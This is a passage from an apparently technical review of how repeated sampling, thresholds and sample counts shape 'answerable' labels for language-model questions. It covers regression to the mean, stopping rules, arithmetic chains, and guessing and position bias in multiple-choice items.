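With 100 samples, the "at least one" rule labels nearly the whole bank answerable, and the "all correct" rule labels almost none of it answerable. Only the fixed-share rule settles on a stable proportion as samples are added, namely the 15% of questions whose success rate is at least 0.8. It is therefore the only rule for which any number of samples can be enough.

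### Questions that pass do worse on a fresh draw

In the invented bank, the questions that pass with at least eight correct answers out of ten have an average empirical accuracy of 92%. If the researcher drew ten new answers to each of them from the same model, the average would be about 86%. It would fall because some questions passed by chance, with more correct answers than the model usually gives them, and new answers wouldn't repeat that luck. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

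The effect is strongest for questions that only just pass. Those with exactly eight correct answers have an average success rate of 72%, because most of them come from the 0.7 group. The rise on the other side of the threshold is small, from 29% to 30%.

A formula in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the size of the drop. That paper is about picking the best of several candidate changes to a system by a noisy score, but the arithmetic carries over:

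expected true value = average + h² × (measured value − average),

where h² is the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from real differences. Animal and plant breeders use the same equation to predict how much of a selected trait the next generation will inherit. In the invented bank, h² is 0.87 with ten samples and the average success rate is 42%. For questions that scored 92%, the formula predicts about 85%, close to the exact answer of 86%. With forty samples h² rises to 0.96, and most of the drop disappears.

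A researcher might measure forgetting by labelling questions, training the model on something else and then retesting it on the answerable ones. Accuracy would fall by six points even if the training had no effect. To avoid this error, the researcher can use the first batch of samples only to choose the questions, and draw a second batch from the model before this training as the baseline.

### Predicting how many samples are enough

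In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) studied labels based on thresholds on repeated answers. When training models on mathematics problems, researchers often set aside a "difficult" group that the model rarely solves. The study used 1,023 problems and a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and called a problem difficult if the model's success rate on it was at most 0.1. To measure agreement between two separate evaluations, the researchers divided the number of problems labelled difficult in both by the number labelled difficult in at least one.

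To predict this agreement, they sample each problem 128 times, estimate the distribution of success rates after allowing for sampling noise, and apply the binomial formula to that distribution for any other number of samples. The predicted agreement is 0.63 with 8 samples, 0.73 with 16 and 0.88 with 128. A stable agreement of 0.80 takes about 40 samples, and 0.90 would take around 242, which is beyond the range of their data.

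Before collecting new evaluations with 40 and 64 samples, Chakma and colleagues predicted agreement of 0.81 and 0.84. The measured values were 0.85 and 0.87, both within the intervals they had stated in advance. A simpler model that gave every problem the same success rate was off by 0.19 to 0.53, which confirms that agreement depends mainly on how many problems are near the threshold. The sample counts apply only to this model, problem set and threshold, but the procedure would also work for answerability labels.

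Adding a few samples can also make agreement worse. If the threshold is 0.1, a problem sampled nine times is labelled "difficult" only if the model never solves it, but with ten samples one success is allowed. For a problem with a success rate of exactly 0.1, the chance of the label "difficult" therefore rises from 39% to 74%. Two papers that use the same percentage with different numbers of samples may have different effective thresholds.

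#### Combining several noisy labels

Chakma and colleagues found that, with a fixed budget of 128 samples per problem, pooling the samples gave more consistent labels than labelling each problem several times and requiring all the labels to agree. Pooling all 128 into one estimate gave an agreement of 0.88 between repeated evaluations. Splitting them into four blocks of 32, and requiring every block to give the label "difficult", gave 0.79. Splitting reduces each block to a yes or no before the "all" rule is applied, which discards how close each result was.

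The published method that they re-examined also had an "all" rule, which removed any problem that earned no reward during training, on the grounds that the model could not solve it. Applied across five training runs, the rule removed every problem that went unrewarded in at least one run and left 74 difficult problems. Removing only those that went unrewarded in all five runs left 228. Of the 218 problems that the stricter version removed, the model solved 116 at least once in a later evaluation with 128 samples.

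The same arithmetic affects labels that combine several questions about one fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) draw eight answers per question at temperature 1 and use a threshold of one half. They count a fact as known if the model passes every question in a set of four about it, and as "encoded" if the model passes either of two tasks that supply the original surrounding text.

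Suppose a model has a success rate of 0.7 on all four questions. It has an 81% chance of passing each one but only a 42% chance of passing all four, so sampling noise would usually exclude a fact that meets the definition. For the encoding tasks, noise can instead include a fact that doesn't meet the definition. A fact with a success rate of 0.4 on both tasks passes at least one of them 32% of the time. Both errors enlarge the measured gap between what a model has encoded and what it knows, which is the paper's main finding. The effect is negligible for facts with success rates near 0 or 1, so its overall size again depends on how many facts lie in between.

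### Eight samples on 791,060 facts

Aijaz and colleagues ran the largest test of sample counts for answerability labels, using their bilingual set of Wikipedia facts and five open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters. They drew eight samples per question at temperature 0.7 and used three labels. A fact is known if at least 75% of the usable samples are correct, weak if at least 25% are, and unknown otherwise. When all eight samples are usable, a known fact has six to eight correct answers, a weak one has two to five, and an unknown one has none or one.

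To test whether fewer samples would be enough, they picked one, two or four of the eight samples at random, recomputed the label and checked whether it matched the original. The table gives the share of labels that matched.

| Model | Unknown facts, 1 sample | Known and weak facts, 1 sample | Known and weak facts, 2 samples | Known and weak facts, 4 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 57% | 75% | 88% |
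| Gemma-4-12B | 99.7% | 67% | 80% | 91% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99.7% | 79% | 87% | 94% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 98.9% | 61% | 76% | 89% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 99.0% | 63% | 77% | 89% |

Aijaz and colleagues conclude that one sample is enough to find unknown facts, and that four or more are needed only to distinguish known facts from weak ones. This advice is sound for their data, but for several reasons the table overstates how well one sample works.

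The values in the first column were almost bound to be high. An unknown fact has at most one correct answer among its eight, so a sample picked from those eight can contradict the label at most one time in eight. Most unknown facts, between 91% and 98% depending on the model, had no correct answer at all, so agreement on them is certain. These shares imply that agreement on unknown facts falls slightly with more samples, to between 95% and 99% with four, because one correct answer in four (25%) is enough for the label "weak" and one in eight is not.

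The column for known and weak facts has the opposite problem. With one sample, accuracy is either 0% or 100%, so no fact can be labelled "weak" and every weak fact counts as a mismatch.

The method also looks better than it is because most facts in the bank are unknown (67% to 93%, depending on the model and language). For Gemma-4-12B, one sample matches the eight-sample label on 96% of all facts, but labelling every fact "unknown" without sampling would match on about 88%, the share of unknown facts implied by the figures. Aijaz and colleagues point out this problem and report a fairer measure: when a single sample is wrong, the eight-sample label is "unknown" 91% to 97% of the time, which is 8 to 20 percentage points better than always guessing "unknown".

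That measure would drop on a less obscure set of questions, because one wrong answer is good evidence of ignorance only when ignorance is common. In the invented bank, only 49% of the questions that a model gets wrong on one try have a success rate below 0.25.

#### The retest

Labels based on eight samples are noisy. To measure this, Aijaz and colleagues drew eight fresh samples from Gemma-4-12B for each of 5,004 facts and labelled the facts again. The new label matched the old one for 98.9% of the facts first labelled unknown, 93.3% of those labelled known and only 59.6% of those labelled weak. A label changed from unknown to known once in 1,814 cases.

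"Weak" is the least stable label because it has a threshold on both sides. A question with a success rate of 0.5, in the middle of the weak range, is labelled "weak" 82% of the time. One with a rate of 0.7, still inside the range, is labelled "known" 55% of the time.

The retest also shows how much reusing the same samples raised agreement in the earlier comparison. For Gemma-4-12B, four of the original eight samples reproduce 91% of the known and weak labels. Eight new samples reproduce only about 84%, if we weight the retest rates by the shares of known and weak facts in the bank. Agreement is lower despite the larger number of samples because the new samples don't share the original samples' random variation. Researchers who want to know how many samples they need should therefore compare separate draws, as Chakma and colleagues do.

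Sampling noise also limits comparisons between models. Two draws from the same model produced known sets with an overlap of 0.87 and unknown sets with an overlap of 0.98, so two different models should not be expected to agree more closely than that. The retest measures only sampling noise, because a grader's consistent mistakes recur on the second draw.

#### What the labels cost

All the experiments together took 1,243 hours on machines with eight H100 processors each. Drawing eight samples for every question took about 7 machine-hours for Llama-3.1-8B and 39 for Gemma-4-12B. It took 250 to 350 each for Qwen3.6-35B and gpt-oss-120B, which reason at length before they answer.

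Aijaz and colleagues propose sampling every question once and adding samples only where the first result suggests that the model may be able to answer. For Gemma-4-12B, they estimate that this would cut the number of samples per question from eight to an average of about 1.4, and the computing time from 39 machine-hours to 7. For the two reasoning models, which can answer more of the questions and so need more follow-up samples, the reduction would be two- to threefold.

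The drawback is that a fact is set aside if the first answer is wrong. At the reported precision, between 3 and 9 of every 100 facts set aside this way would have been labelled weak or known with eight samples. For a question with a success rate of 0.5, the first answer is wrong half the time. These errors may be acceptable in a training set of refusals, but a test set built this way would lose many of its borderline questions.

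They also tested a method that needs no samples. A linear probe on the model's internal state, read just before it begins to answer, separated known from unknown facts with an AUC of 0.89 to 0.95. (AUC is the chance that the probe ranks a random known fact above a random unknown one.) Replacing the first round of sampling with this probe would reduce the computing time for Gemma-4-12B to about 3 machine-hours. But the test used equal numbers of known facts and facts with no correct answer in eight samples, and left out weak facts and those with a single correct answer. It therefore provides little evidence about the questions for which extra samples matter most.

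### More questions or more samples per question

A researcher who can draw 10,000 samples could ask 1,000 questions ten times each, or 10,000 questions once each. The better choice depends on whether the aim is to estimate an average across questions or to label each question.

For the average success rate over a large population of questions, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, give the variance of the estimate as

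(σ² + w/R) / N,

where N is the number of questions, R the number of samples per question, σ² the variance of success rates between questions, and w the average of p(1 − p). Repeats shrink only the second term, while new questions shrink both. With success rates distributed as in the invented bank, 1,000 questions with ten samples each give a standard error of 1.1 percentage points, and 10,000 questions with one sample each give 0.5.

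Zhou and colleagues measured both terms for 16 models on 99 programming problems, running each problem five times, mostly at a temperature of 0.3. On average, 79.7% of problems passed all five runs or failed all five, so there was little variation between runs to average out. Even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model. Repeats would help more at higher temperatures or with more problems of medium difficulty.

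For labels, however, it is better to take more samples of fewer questions. With a threshold of 0.8, a label from a single sample is wrong for 29% of the questions in the invented bank, compared with 7% for ten samples. For the same total number of samples, taking one per question would label ten times as many questions, but with about four times the error rate.

Adding more questions can't make up for having too few samples per question, as Singh and Singh prove in a more general form. Suppose every question in one bank has a success rate of 0.5, while in another bank half the questions have a success rate of 1 and half have a success rate of 0. With one sample per question, both banks give 50% correct answers, however many questions they contain, even though all the questions in the first are borderline and none in the second are. In general, n samples per question reveal only the first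 n moments of the distribution of success rates (the averages of p, p², and so on up to pⁿ). Extra questions make the estimates of those moments more precise but don't reveal any higher moments.

A mixed design can cover every task and still repeat some of them. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) divides 1,100 runs among 880 coding tasks by running each task once and a random 220 of them a second time. Researchers can use the repeats to estimate how often two runs of the same task disagree, and therefore how far to trust the single runs. Compared with spreading the same number of runs at random, this design gave narrower confidence intervals for the average score in 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%.

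Someone building labels can use a pilot of this kind to find out how many questions lie near the threshold. Two runs per question are too few to show this in detail. But a pilot with a hundred samples for each of a few hundred questions, analysed in the way Chakma and colleagues propose, would show whether the full dataset needs eight or eighty samples per question.

Extra samples can also be spread over different versions of the prompt. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) compares ways of allocating samples when estimating accuracy on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. Asking each question three times with the same prompt gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of first adding questions and then, once those ran out, adding different versions of the prompt. For labels, using several prompts means estimating the average success rate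 over several wordings instead of the rate under one. That average is often closer to what a researcher means by knowing a fact, and SliCK works this way.

### Stopping once the label is settled

Many samples come after the label can no longer change. Under a rule of at least eight correct out of ten, the label is fixed once a question gets a third wrong answer or an eighth correct one. Stopping at that point gives the same labels as always drawing ten. In the invented bank, it reduces the average from 10 samples per question to 5.4. Questions with a success rate of 0.05 need 3.2 samples on average, while those with a rate of 0.95 need 8.4.

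How much early stopping saves depends on the labelling rule. Aijaz and colleagues call a fact unknown if at most one of eight answers is correct, so that label is certain only after seven wrong answers. Exact stopping would therefore save them only one sample in eight on most of their bank. They save more by accepting some errors. Stopping early also means that questions have different numbers of samples. If sampling stops after three wrong answers, the question's empirical accuracy is very rough, even though its label is the same as it would have been with ten.

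Stopping as soon as the running share of correct answers reaches the threshold passes too many questions. A question that the model answers correctly half the time has a 50% chance of passing on the first sample, because one correct answer makes the running share 100%. Under the fixed rule of eight out of ten, it would pass 5% of the time. Checking an ordinary 95% confidence interval after every sample has the same problem, because its guarantee holds only for a single look at the data. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses a confidence sequence, a series of wider intervals that all contain the true success rate with the stated probability, however often the researcher looks.

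The statistician Abraham Wald developed the classic solution in the 1940s for quality control. The researcher chooses one success rate that is clearly too low, say 0.6, and one that is clearly high enough, say 0.9. Each correct answer adds ln(0.9/0.6) ≈ 0.41 to a running total, and each wrong answer adds ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ −1.39. Sampling stops when the total goes above 2.94 or below −2.94. This keeps the error rate at about 5% or less for questions whose true success rate is at most 0.6 or at least 0.9. Eight correct answers in a row from the start are enough to pass, and three wrong ones are enough to fail. Mixed results require more samples.

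Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describes software for the UK AI Security Institute that instead stops sampling when the estimate is precise enough, without reference to any threshold. In tests with 200 questions and ten planned repeats of each, it removed 57% to 97% of the planned samples, and the overall scores changed by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of that reduction would not apply to labelling, because an overall score can be precise long before each question has enough samples of its own.

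Precision is also the wrong target for a label. A success rate of 0.5 takes the most samples to estimate precisely, but it is usually easy to tell that it falls below a threshold of 0.8. The software does have one feature that would be useful for labelling: when measured performance is below 1%, it treats its interval as five times wider than it is and keeps sampling, since a run of failures can look precise only because a rare success has not yet appeared.

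To measure rare successes, the researchers in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) drew at least 16,384 samples per problem, then continued until they had ten correct ones or had reached 32,768 samples. Ten successes are enough to estimate even a tiny success rate to within about a third of its value. Few labelling projects could draw this many samples, and only an "at least one" rule would require it.

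Under any stopping rule, a question whose success rate is right at the threshold may never get a clear label. Researchers therefore have to set a maximum number of samples and decide what to do with the questions that reach it. Dropping these questions creates a discard band whose width depends on the maximum. Keeping them with a third label, such as "undecided", requires no more samples and lets later users of the data decide how to treat them.

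## Arithmetic and multiple-choice questions

A success rate of 0.5 can have very different causes. If the answer is the name of a town, the model may assign about equal probability to two names. In a long calculation, it may use the right method but make a slip half the time. On a multiple-choice question, it may rule out two of the four options and guess between the others.

For GRADE, Wang and colleagues labelled questions of all three kinds. They used three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B) and six datasets, and dropped the questions between the two thresholds:

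| Dataset | Kind of question | Samples | Thresholds | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Open, combining several facts | 10 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 92.4% |
| Natural Questions | Open, from Google searches | 10 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 91.5% |
| TriviaQA | Open, trivia | 10 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 87.2% |
| MMLU | Multiple choice, 57 subjects | 10 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 76.9% |
| GSM8K | Worked, school mathematics | 5 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 87.8% |
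| MATH | Worked, competition mathematics | 5 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 82.0% |

GSM8K and TriviaQA look similar here, but their discard bands differ in width. If success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, every possible number of correct answers would be equally likely. With ten samples, the band covers five of the eleven possible counts (3 to 7), so it would discard 45% of questions. With five samples, a band covering two of the six possible counts (2 and 3) would discard 33%.

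The band removed 17% to 28% as many questions from the three open datasets as it would have if success rates were evenly spread. The figure was 37% for GSM8K and about half for MMLU and MATH. Middling success rates therefore seem to be more common in worked and multiple-choice questions than in open ones. The GSM8K figure holds only if the band removed questions with two or three correct answers, which the paper leaves unclear.

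### Thresholds of 0.6 and 0.4 with five samples

Five samples can give only six results, so it matters whether a threshold includes its own value:

| Correct out of 5 | 0.6 and 0.4, limits included | 0.6 and 0.4, limits excluded | 0.8 and 0.2, limits included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Unanswerable | Unanswerable | Unanswerable |
| 2 | Unanswerable | Dropped | Dropped |
| 3 | Answerable | Dropped | Dropped |
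| 4 or 5 | Answerable | Answerable | Answerable |

If the limits are included, every result gets a label and none is discarded. If they are excluded, the rule gives the same labels as thresholds of 0.8 and 0.2, so the thresholds for GSM8K are no looser than those for MATH.

Wang and colleagues report that 87.8% of GSM8K questions remained after filtering, but an empty band would have removed none. The caption above that figure gives the thresholds as at least 0.8 and at most 0.2 for all six datasets. Their main text describes a third rule, under which a question is answerable if its accuracy exceeds a single threshold and unanswerable otherwise, so it would not remove any questions either.

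Most likely, questions with two or three correct answers were dropped. But a rule that included one limit and excluded the other would also remove some questions, so the retention figure does not show which rule was used.

Whether the limits are included affects the labels a good deal. If they are, a question with a success rate of 0.4 has a 32% chance of counting as answerable. Excluding them lowers the chance to 9%, and the question is then most often dropped.

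Five samples also make the 0.8 threshold noisier than it is for the other datasets. A question with a success rate of 0.6 gets at least four correct answers out of five 34% of the time, but at least eight out of ten only 17% of the time.

### One slip in a chain of steps

Recalling the capital of Toledo District takes one step. A word problem takes several, and a wrong number early on can spoil everything after it. If a problem has N steps, each step is right with probability s, and errors are independent, the success rate is

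p = s^N.

A model that gets 95% of steps right would solve 77% of five-step problems, 60% of ten-step problems and 36% of twenty-step problems. Its success rate would be between 0.2 and 0.8 on every problem with 5 to 31 steps. The model's skill at a single step is the same in all these problems, so an intermediate success rate here suggests that the model has the skill but applies it unreliably.

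*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) has an extreme example. A small reasoning model, R1-1.5B, added three-digit numbers in base 7 correctly on only 8% of first attempts, but it found the right answer to 98% of the problems within 32 attempts. Such sums have hundreds of possible answers, so guessing cannot explain this. At an 8% success rate, a rule that allows at most one correct answer out of five would label a problem unanswerable 95% of the time. The rule would give the same label to base-7 multiplication with seven or more digits, where the same model never succeeded in 32 attempts.

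The formula is only a rough guide, because a model can get a step wrong and still reach the correct answer. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) checked the intermediate steps of ten models on long arithmetic procedures. For seven of them, 12% to 20% of all examples had a wrong step and a correct final answer. Arithmetic slips were the most common first error, but errors such as skipped steps and swapped numbers grew from 22.5% to 36.3% of first errors as the procedures got longer. Many failures also had nothing to do with arithmetic. The grader could not find a readable final answer in 28.8% of incorrect responses at 5 steps and 43.1% at 95 steps.

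The "one slip" account looks weak for GSM8K. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) altered numbers in the written reasoning of Gemma 2 9B, one of the models that Wang and colleagues labelled. The error carried through to the answer in 64.5% to 68.1% of cases on a set of multistep arithmetic problems, but in only 5.9% to 8.6% on GSM8K. The size of the alteration made little difference. A model may recover more easily from an inserted number that clashes with the surrounding text than from its own mistake. Still, the result gives little support to setting a special threshold for GSM8K on the grounds that one wrong step is likely to spoil the answer.

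Accuracy can drop suddenly, rather than gradually, as problems require more steps. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), GPT-4o mini solved every problem with up to four dependent steps and none with five or more. All seven models scored zero at twelve steps. If each step had an independent 95% chance of being correct, they would still have solved about 54% of those problems, so something other than independent errors must have caused the collapse.

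### Boundaries at fixed accuracies

Chen, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking the Capabilities of Thought*, draw two boundaries for reasoning tasks. A task is "completely feasible" up to the difficulty at which accuracy falls to 90%, and "completely infeasible" from the point where it falls to 10%. GPT-3.5-Turbo multiplied with over 90% accuracy when the product was below about 220,000, and with under 10% accuracy when it was above 2 million. When the model had to plan a solution in words, its accuracy was over 90% for fewer than two steps and under 10% for more than four. The follow-up, *RBF++* (2025), keeps the same two limits.

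These accuracies are averages over many problems of similar difficulty, so 50% could mean that the model solves each problem half the time, or that it always solves half of them and never solves the rest. Chen and colleagues found that taking the most common of several answers raised accuracy in the middle zone but not in the infeasible one. Voting would change nothing if the model always solved some problems and never solved the rest, so the model must solve at least some middle-zone problems on some attempts and not others.

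Other researchers count problems directly. The usual measure for repeated attempts is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, generalise it to the chance that at least a share τ of k answers is correct. If c of a problem's n recorded answers are correct, that chance is

Σ C(c, j) C(n − c, k − j) / C(n, k), summed over j from τk (rounded up) to k.

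This averages over all possible draws of k answers from the n, so a borderline problem adds a fraction to the score rather than a noisy 0 or 1. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) uses the measure alongside pass@k and a stricter measure, the probability that all k answers are correct.

Liu and colleagues recorded 48 answers to each problem in a set of competition and exam mathematics problems. The table gives the shares for draws of 16. The last two columns are calculated from Liu and colleagues' scores.

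| Model | At least 8 of 16 correct | All 16 correct | 8 to 15 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 4.5% | 13.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 36.5% | 16.0% | 20.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 83.6% | 69.5% | 14.1% |

The two small models, both among those labelled for GRADE, solved more problems unreliably than perfectly. For DeepSeek R1, a much stronger reasoning model, the reverse was true. The effect of a threshold therefore depends on the model as well as the subject.

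Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, define Cover@τ as the share of problems with a success rate of at least τ. A single threshold at τ would label this share answerable if success rates were known exactly. They report Cover@τ at 0.2 and 0.8, the same values as in GRADE. On five tasks from the mathematics set OMEGA, Qwen 2.5 7B had a success rate of at least 0.2 on 14.9% of problems and at least 0.8 on 1.1%, so 13.8% of problems fell between the two thresholds.

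The threshold also changed which training method looked better. A model trained with GRPO did better than one trained with GSPO at a threshold of 0.2 (22.7% to 20.3%) but worse at 0.8 (12.0% to 15.4%).

Dragoi and colleagues prove that pass@k is a weighted average of these shares:

pass@k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) Cover@τ dτ, over τ from 0 to 1.

For k = 10, pass@k puts 89% of its weight on success-rate thresholds below 0.2. It therefore gives rare successes a lot of credit, and some of those are due to luck, even in mathematics. The answers to one set of OMEGA probability problems took only 30 different values, and the untrained model gave the right answer to every problem within 8,192 attempts.

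It is doubtful whether "knowledge" is the right word here. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Before You Fail*, distinguish a knowledge boundary, which concerns stored facts, from a capability boundary, which concerns the reasoning tasks a model can solve. They call their capability boundary "operational" because it separates solved from unsolved problems only under a fixed setup. Using a model's internal state before the model began to reason, a linear classifier distinguished solved from unsolved problems with 97% to 99% accuracy. They caution that the classifier may partly be detecting question difficulty.

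### Whether arithmetic deserves a looser threshold

The best argument for a looser threshold is that most numerical answers are hard to guess, so three correct answers out of five are good evidence that a model can carry out the method. A threshold of 0.8 would treat many such problems as borderline or unanswerable, and a model trained on those labels might learn to decline problems it can solve. Voting can also give a reliable answer when the success rate is middling. If a model is right 40% of the time and its mistakes are scattered over many numbers, the right answer will usually be the most common one.

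But the label then describes the model together with a voting procedure. If a question has a success rate of 0.6, someone who asks it once has a 40% chance of getting a wrong answer. By the earlier calculation for thresholds, a cut-off of 0.6 means that a mistake cancels one and a half correct answers, while a cut-off of 0.8 means that it cancels four. There is little obvious reason to penalise mistakes in arithmetic less than mistakes about trivia, unless the user can check the result.

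Wang and colleagues train detectors on one dataset and test them on another. If the threshold for "answerable" is 0.6 in one and 0.8 in the other, part of any loss in accuracy could come from the change of definition. Moving the thresholds to the middle also removes the discard band, which protects against the noise of using only five samples.

Taking more samples and using a wider set of labels would be better than loosening the threshold. With ten or twenty samples, a researcher could keep the thresholds at 0.8 and 0.2 and label the middle group "unreliable". Later users could then decide how to treat that group based on whether voting or a calculator is available.

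### Guessing among four options

A model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly by guessing. The table applies GRADE's thresholds of eight and two correct answers out of ten to several ways of guessing among four options.

| How the model chooses | Success rate | Answerable | Unanswerable | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses afresh each time | 0.25 | 0.04% | 53% | 47% |
| Rules out one option, then guesses | 0.33 | 0.3% | 30% | 70% |
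| Rules out two options, then guesses | 0.5 | 5.5% | 5.5% | 89% |
| Always picks the same letter | 0 or 1 | 25% | 75% | none |

The upper threshold works well when the model guesses afresh on each sample, but the lower one fails because 0.2 is below the 0.25 accuracy expected from guessing. Taking more samples makes this worse. With 100 samples, only about 15% of purely guessed questions would be labelled unanswerable, and the rest would be dropped. The "unanswerable" set would then consist mainly of questions on which the model keeps choosing the same wrong option, rather than questions on which it has no idea. This may be one reason MMLU had the lowest retention in GRADE, though partial knowledge would also lower retention.

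A habit of always picking the same letter is more dangerous, because all ten samples will then be correct on about a quarter of four-option questions, and those questions will look well known. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, gave models the options from a Ukrainian examination for judges without the questions. Llama 3.1 8B picked option A on 92% of items. Option A was correct on 28.9% of the examination, so always picking it would score above the 25% expected by chance.

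Models' preferences for certain answer positions are weaker when they can see the question. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the right answer to A, B, C and D in turn for every MMLU question. For Qwen3-1.7B, the largest gap in accuracy between positions was 57 points when the prompt included five example questions answered without reasoning, but only 5.5 points when the examples showed step-by-step reasoning. For Qwen3-8B, asked to answer directly with no examples, the gap was 6.6 points. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced this to 5.0 points, and reduced DeepSeek-V4's gap from 8.1 points to 1.5. GPT-5.2 had a gap of 3.6 points either way. Position had almost no effect on DeepSeek-V3.2 with its long reasoning mode on.

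Differences in overall accuracy understate how much the order of the options affects labels, because some questions go from right to wrong while others go from wrong to right. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) reports that, across 41 model versions and 12 benchmarks, the share of questions whose chosen option changed with the order was correlated with accuracy and uncertainty. Order therefore seems to matter most on questions where the model's uncertainty is already high.

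### Changing the order of the options

The simplest remedy is to spread the samples over several orders of the options. The rotations ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC put each option in each place once. A model that always picks the first option is then right in exactly a quarter of the samples, so none of its questions pass the upper threshold. But a quarter is still above 0.2, so with two samples per rotation all of these questions would be dropped.

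Rotation also leaves some order effects in place. Yuan and Yuan (2026) point out in *Rotation Is Not Enough* that it keeps the options in the same circular sequence: B always comes right after A, unless A is last, in which case B is first. If a model favours A when it precedes B, B when it precedes C and C when it precedes A, rotating those three options does not cancel the preference, but reversing their order does.

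They recommend a Williams square, which for four options gives the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB. Each option still appears once in each position, each order appears with its reverse, and every pair of options is adjacent equally often. When the number of options is even, this design needs no more runs than rotation.

On six-option questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, averaging Qwen3.8-27B's predictions over six rotations left 13.5% of the variation due to option order, while averaging over six Williams orders left 5.2%. When Yuan and Yuan repeated the averaging from different starting orders, the model's chosen answer changed on 14.2% of questions with rotations and 9.7% with Williams orders. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 27.5% and 20.0%. Average accuracy across seven models rose by only 0.69 percentage points, so the benefit for labels is mostly that fewer of them depend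 on an arbitrary order.

A stricter approach, CircularEval, counts a question as correct only if the model is right under every rotation of the options. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, note that this cuts the chance of guessing a four-option question from 1/4 to 1/256. But as with any rule that requires every answer to be correct, occasional errors add up. A model that is right 90% of the time in each order passes only 66% of the time, so failure is weak evidence of whether it knows the answer.

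*Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) uses a more lenient test, counting a question as correct if the model's most frequent choice over all 24 orders of the options is right. *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025) splits a five-option question into five yes-or-no questions, and the model must answer all five correctly. This lowers the chance of passing by guessing from 20% to about 3%, and the model can no longer choose an option merely because the others look worse.

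Shuffling the options does not remove clues in their wording. Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 each set of options eight times in random orders, without the question. It chose the right option all eight times for 11.8% of the 11,990 items, whereas random guessing would be expected to do so for only 0.2 items in total. One question asked what a child under 14 may do independently. The options included "minor everyday transactions" and "various everyday transactions", and only "minor" matches the wording of the Ukrainian civil code. A model that recognises the phrase knows something about the law, but it can choose the right option without seeing the question.

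Filtering out such items with one model does not stop a stronger model from guessing the rest. After Ovcharov removed every item that Haiku got right at least five times out of eight, Haiku scored 20.4% on the remaining items without the questions, while GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%. Of eighteen models that took no part in the filtering, four stayed well above chance after a correction for bias toward certain answer positions, and the other fourteen were within about three percentage points of chance. The filter did remove items that many models can guess, since eleven of twelve models got 52% to 79% of them right without the questions. On a different legal examination, whose options were references such as "i and iii", the same test gave results no better than chance.

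### Taking the right option away

A model that has learned the answer to a question should be able to detect when that answer is missing. *None of the Others* (2025) replaces the correct option with "None of the other answers", so the model can't match a familiar answer to a familiar question and has to reject every other option. But "None of the other answers" is common in real examinations and rarely correct, so a model may have learned not to choose it and may score below chance.

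Eltahir and colleagues pooled the options from several questions on the same passage or topic into one long list and asked models to match each question to an option. In one test, they deleted two of every five correct answers and told the models they could reply "none". Seven of the eight open-weight models still answered 87% to 100% of the questions whose correct answer had been deleted.

When each question listed "none of these" among its own options, Qwen 2.5 7B chose a wrong answer on 38% of the questions with no right option, compared with 94.5% in the pooled test. It also declined 27% of the questions that had a right option, up from 3%. Removing the right option therefore tests a model's willingness to reject the whole list as well as its knowledge, and the result depends heavily on how the prompt lets the model decline.

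The pooled lists are more informative when they include the correct answer to every question. A model that recognises the right answer should score just as well on a longer list, while one that relied on ruling out three weak alternatives should do worse. On MMLU-Pro, with three ten-option questions per list, accuracy fell from 42.6% to 25.0% for Qwen 2.5 7B and from 89.8% to 88.6% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Small models of the kind labelled in GRADE may therefore get many of their correct multiple-choice answers by elimination.

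Elimination can involve real knowledge, though. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question with the options styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might use a shallow trick and pick the can because it is the only drink, or it might use relevant facts to infer that the question is about recycling. Repeated sampling labels the question the same way in both cases.

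### Moving the thresholds

A researcher can also keep the questions and correct the thresholds for chance. *MuseBench* (2026) rescales accuracy *a* on a question with K options as

(a − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K),

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. Setting this to 0.8 and 0.2 and solving for *a* gives thresholds of 0.85 and 0.40 for four options. With ten samples, a question then needs at least nine correct answers to be answerable and at most four to be unanswerable. Fresh guessing earns the label "unanswerable" 92% of the time under this rule, compared with 53% under GRADE's.

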